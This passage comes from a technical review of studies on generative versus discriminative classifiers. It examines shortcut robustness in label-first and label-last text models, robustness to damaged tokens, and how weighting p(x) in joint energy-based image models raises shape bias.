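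However, the 0.0% is not evidence of a shortcut. The smallest label-first model has an accuracy of 88.6% and a weighted F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.833, exactly what a classifier gets by always answering "non-toxic". This model learned nothing useful about toxicity, so it can't have learned to rely on identity.

The larger label-first models probably also predict "toxic" too rarely, whereas Li, Kumar and Pathak's predict it too often. Li, Kumar and Pathak selected their models by class-balanced accuracy, which gives toxic comments half the weight, while Kasa and colleagues used weighted F1, which gives them about a ninth. Kasa and colleagues say they assume equal priors, but their scoring formula starts its sum at the label token, so applying it literally would bring the prior back in.

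Selection is unlikely to explain everything. The two teams' label-last models have almost the same overall accuracy, 91.7% and 91.6%, but their worst-group accuracies are 35.4% and 52.9%. Overall accuracy barely changes near the best threshold, so a small shift in the threshold could account for part of this difference. Chance could also contribute, since Kasa and colleagues used a single random seed, and the results of Seo and Han's unscaled encoder had a standard deviation of 6.8 points over three runs. The objective swap on CivilComments therefore shows that the label's position matters, but not which position makes a classifier more robust.

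A second experiment by Kasa and colleagues is less open to the threshold objection. They had a language model rewrite positive and negative sentences from film reviews in Gen Z slang or Shakespearean English. In the most extreme training set, 90% of the positive sentences were in slang and 90% of the negative ones in Shakespearean English. At test time, the style was random. Worst-group accuracy fell almost to zero for label-first GPT-2 and to about 27% for BERT. Neither sentiment is rare in this dataset, so a missing prior cannot explain the failure, but the difference in architecture might.

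Kasa and colleagues also report an overall accuracy of about 90% for both models. If the test sentences had random styles, a group that is almost always misclassified would make up about a quarter of the test set and limit overall accuracy to roughly 75%. The 90% was therefore presumably measured on test sentences that keep the training correlation.

### Missing and replaced words

Kasa, Gupta and colleagues tested robustness to damaged text, which is different from robustness to shortcuts, in transformers they had trained from scratch on nine text datasets. Label-first models were generally more accurate with few training examples, and label-last models with the full datasets. The researchers then deleted random tokens from the test texts, or replaced them with other random tokens, until a model's weighted F1 score had dropped by 10%. The table shows how much damage this took for 12-layer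 models, averaged over the datasets.

| Model | Tokens deleted (%) | Tokens replaced (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, label first | 37.8 | 28.9 |
| Autoregressive, label last | 46.7 | 22.2 |
| Encoder, p(y\|x) | 51.1 | 32.2 |
| Masked language model | 34.4 | 31.1 |
| Text diffusion | 54.4 | 35.6 |

Putting the label first makes the generative classifier more robust to replaced tokens but less robust to deleted ones, including in the 6-layer models. Kasa, Gupta and colleagues suggest that random tokens directly disturb a label-last model's prediction, whereas a label-first model scores the whole text under each label and can discount the random tokens. The generative classifier is less robust than the ordinary encoder in both cases.

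The diffusion model is the most robust to damaged text. It is trained to restore masked tokens, with anywhere from a few to all of them masked, but it classifies by predicting a masked label from the text, so it never compares p(x|y) between labels. The masked language model is trained in a similar way but with only 15% of the tokens masked, and it is the least robust to deletions. This suggests that training on heavily masked inputs can make a classifier robust without generative scoring. However, deleting words resembles masking them, so the deletion test favours the diffusion model. Among the 6-layer models, the encoder did slightly better than the diffusion model on replaced tokens.

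### A classifier that is also a model of images

The text experiments cannot explain shape bias. For images, Chang Ortega and colleagues used joint energy-based models, which get both a classifier and a model of the image distribution from one network. An ordinary classifier computes one number per label, called a logit, and turns these numbers into probabilities. Writing f_y(x) for the logit of label y, a joint energy-based model defines

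p(x, y) = exp(f_y(x)) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes all the probabilities add up to 1. (The energy is −f_y(x), so a low energy means a probable combination of image and label.) Two formulas follow:

p(y|x) = exp(f_y(x)) / Σ_k exp(f_k(x))

p(x) = Σ_k exp(f_k(x)) / Z

The first formula is the usual one for a classifier's probabilities and depends only on the differences between the logits, while the second also depends on their overall level. If an image has logits of 2 for "cat" and 0 for "dog", the network gives "cat" a probability of 88%. Adding 5 to both logits leaves the 88% unchanged but makes the image e⁵ ≈ 148 times as probable. An ordinary classifier never has to learn this level, but a joint energy-based model uses it to distinguish probable images from improbable ones.

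Nobody can compute Z for realistic images, because it sums over every possible image. Training therefore raises the probability of real images and lowers that of images the model generates. The network generates these images by starting from a stored sample and taking 20 steps of Langevin dynamics. Each step changes the image slightly in the direction that makes it more probable and adds a little Gaussian noise.

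A coefficient α between 0 and 1 mixes the two objectives. Training maximises the average of

α · r · log p(x) + (1 − α) · log p(y|x)

The factor r is the length of the discriminative gradient divided by the length of the generative one. It keeps either objective from dominating the other. Chang Ortega and colleagues trained 11 versions of a Wide ResNet, a convolutional network, on ImageNet, one for each value of α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

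### Shape bias rises with the weight on p(x)

Shape bias increased steadily with α and came close to 70% in the best mixed models, well above a standard ResNet-50's. Chang Ortega and colleagues plot the scores for each α but don't list them, so the exact size of each increase is not available. Their explanation is that local texture may be enough to predict a label, but an image is only probable as a whole if its parts fit together, which depends largely on shape.

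The mixed models had higher error consistency with people on the 17-dataset benchmark than the models at either end of the scale, but lower than Imagen and Stable Diffusion. The researchers also compared the models with people on four other kinds of judgement. Across all six tests, the most human-like version had an α between 0.3 and 0.8, usually 0.5 or 0.6. They conclude that human-like vision requires a balance between generative and discriminative learning.

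For shape bias, this conclusion depends on how similarity to people is measured. Shape bias keeps rising towards the human 96% as α increases, so by that score alone a higher α is better. The conclusion is instead based on the distance from people on a graph of shape bias against accuracy. By that measure the best α is lower, presumably because accuracy suffers when the labels get little weight in training.

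That loss of accuracy also makes the rise in shape bias hard to interpret. The score could increase without the network classifying more images by shape, as may have happened with the noise-trained ResNet-50.

### Where the generative classifier is on this scale

The version with α = 1 learns p(x) from images without labels, so it is not a generative classifier. Nothing ties each logit to a particular category, so its predicted labels are random. Its poor classification scores are therefore not evidence about models of p(x|y).

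A generative classifier with a learned prior maximises log p(x, y), which equals log p(x) + log p(y|x). The two terms have equal weight when α · r = 1 − α, or

α = 1 / (1 + r)

If the two gradients have the same length, the generative classifier is at α = 0.5. If the generative gradient is ten times as long, r is 0.1 and α ≈ 0.91. If it is a tenth as long, α ≈ 0.09. Chang Ortega and colleagues report that the lengths can differ by orders of magnitude, so the generative classifier could be almost anywhere between α = 0 and α = 1, and its α can change during training. The success of the mixed models is therefore compatible with the claim that generative classifiers are more human-like.

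Two of the six tests give a fair result at α = 1 because they use the network's internal features instead of its labels. One compares judgements of how similar two image patches look, and the other compares judgements of how glossy a surface is. A mixed model did best on both. On gloss, the purely discriminative model also beat the purely generative one. This reverses a 2021 result, where a generative model predicted people's judgements better than a ResNet, which had a different architecture. At least in this case, an apparent benefit of the generative objective disappeared when the models shared an architecture.

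### Noise, compressed images and training time

The experiment still includes some noise. Langevin dynamics adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.009 to 0.02 to the generated images, and the researchers also found it helpful to add noise of about 0.05 to the training inputs. Both amounts are small, and even the stronger noise in Kihara and colleagues' experiment raised shape bias by less than five points, although that noise was on pixels. If the input noise was the same in all 11 versions, it cannot explain why shape bias rose with α. The Langevin noise matters more as α rises, but it is probably too weak to hide texture.

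All the ImageNet versions took as input latents from a pretrained autoencoder whose later training included web images. Chang Ortega and colleagues checked that the autoencoder alone was less human-like than the mixed models, and that a discriminative network was about as accurate when trained on pixels as on latents. The autoencoder is the same for every α, so it cannot produce the trend by itself. But latents contain less fine texture than pixels, and a model of p(x) trained on pixels might use more of its capacity for texture and gain less shape bias.

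The versions with α of 0.7 or more also trained for longer, up to five days instead of four (about 400 epochs instead of 320), because they took longer to converge. Longer training can raise shape bias, but this much extra training is unlikely to explain most of the trend.

Chang Ortega and colleagues also kept the trained networks fixed and changed the cue-conflict images. Before the network classified each image, they applied Langevin steps to make it more probable under the model. This raised shape bias in the versions with α of 0.3 or more but had almost no effect on the discriminative version (α = 0). The steps weakened fine texture and preserved the overall shape, so they may work partly by blurring the image. But the blur comes from what the network has learned about images, since the same procedure did little at α = 0.

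### Why p(x) helped with images but not with text

Adding p(x) to a discriminative objective raised shape bias in the joint energy-based models but did not change the worst-group accuracy of Li, Kumar and Pathak's text classifier. Shape bias may be easier to change than worst-group accuracy. The networks also connect the two objectives differently. In a joint energy-based model, the same logits determine the label and the probability of the image, so learning p(x) changes the label scores directly. In the label-last transformer, the word and label predictions share most of the network but come from different positions in the sequence, so the network can improve one without changing the other.

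The image experiment is a cleaner test of the training objective than any comparison with a diffusion classifier, because the scoring rule is the same for every α. The label with the highest logit has both the highest p(x, y) and the highest p(y|x). The increase in shape bias therefore cannot come from averaging over noisy copies or comparing reconstructions. This is the best evidence so far that modelling images can itself make a classifier prefer shape. The effect is limited, though, and even the best mixed models remain more than 20 points below Stable Diffusion and Parti in shape bias.
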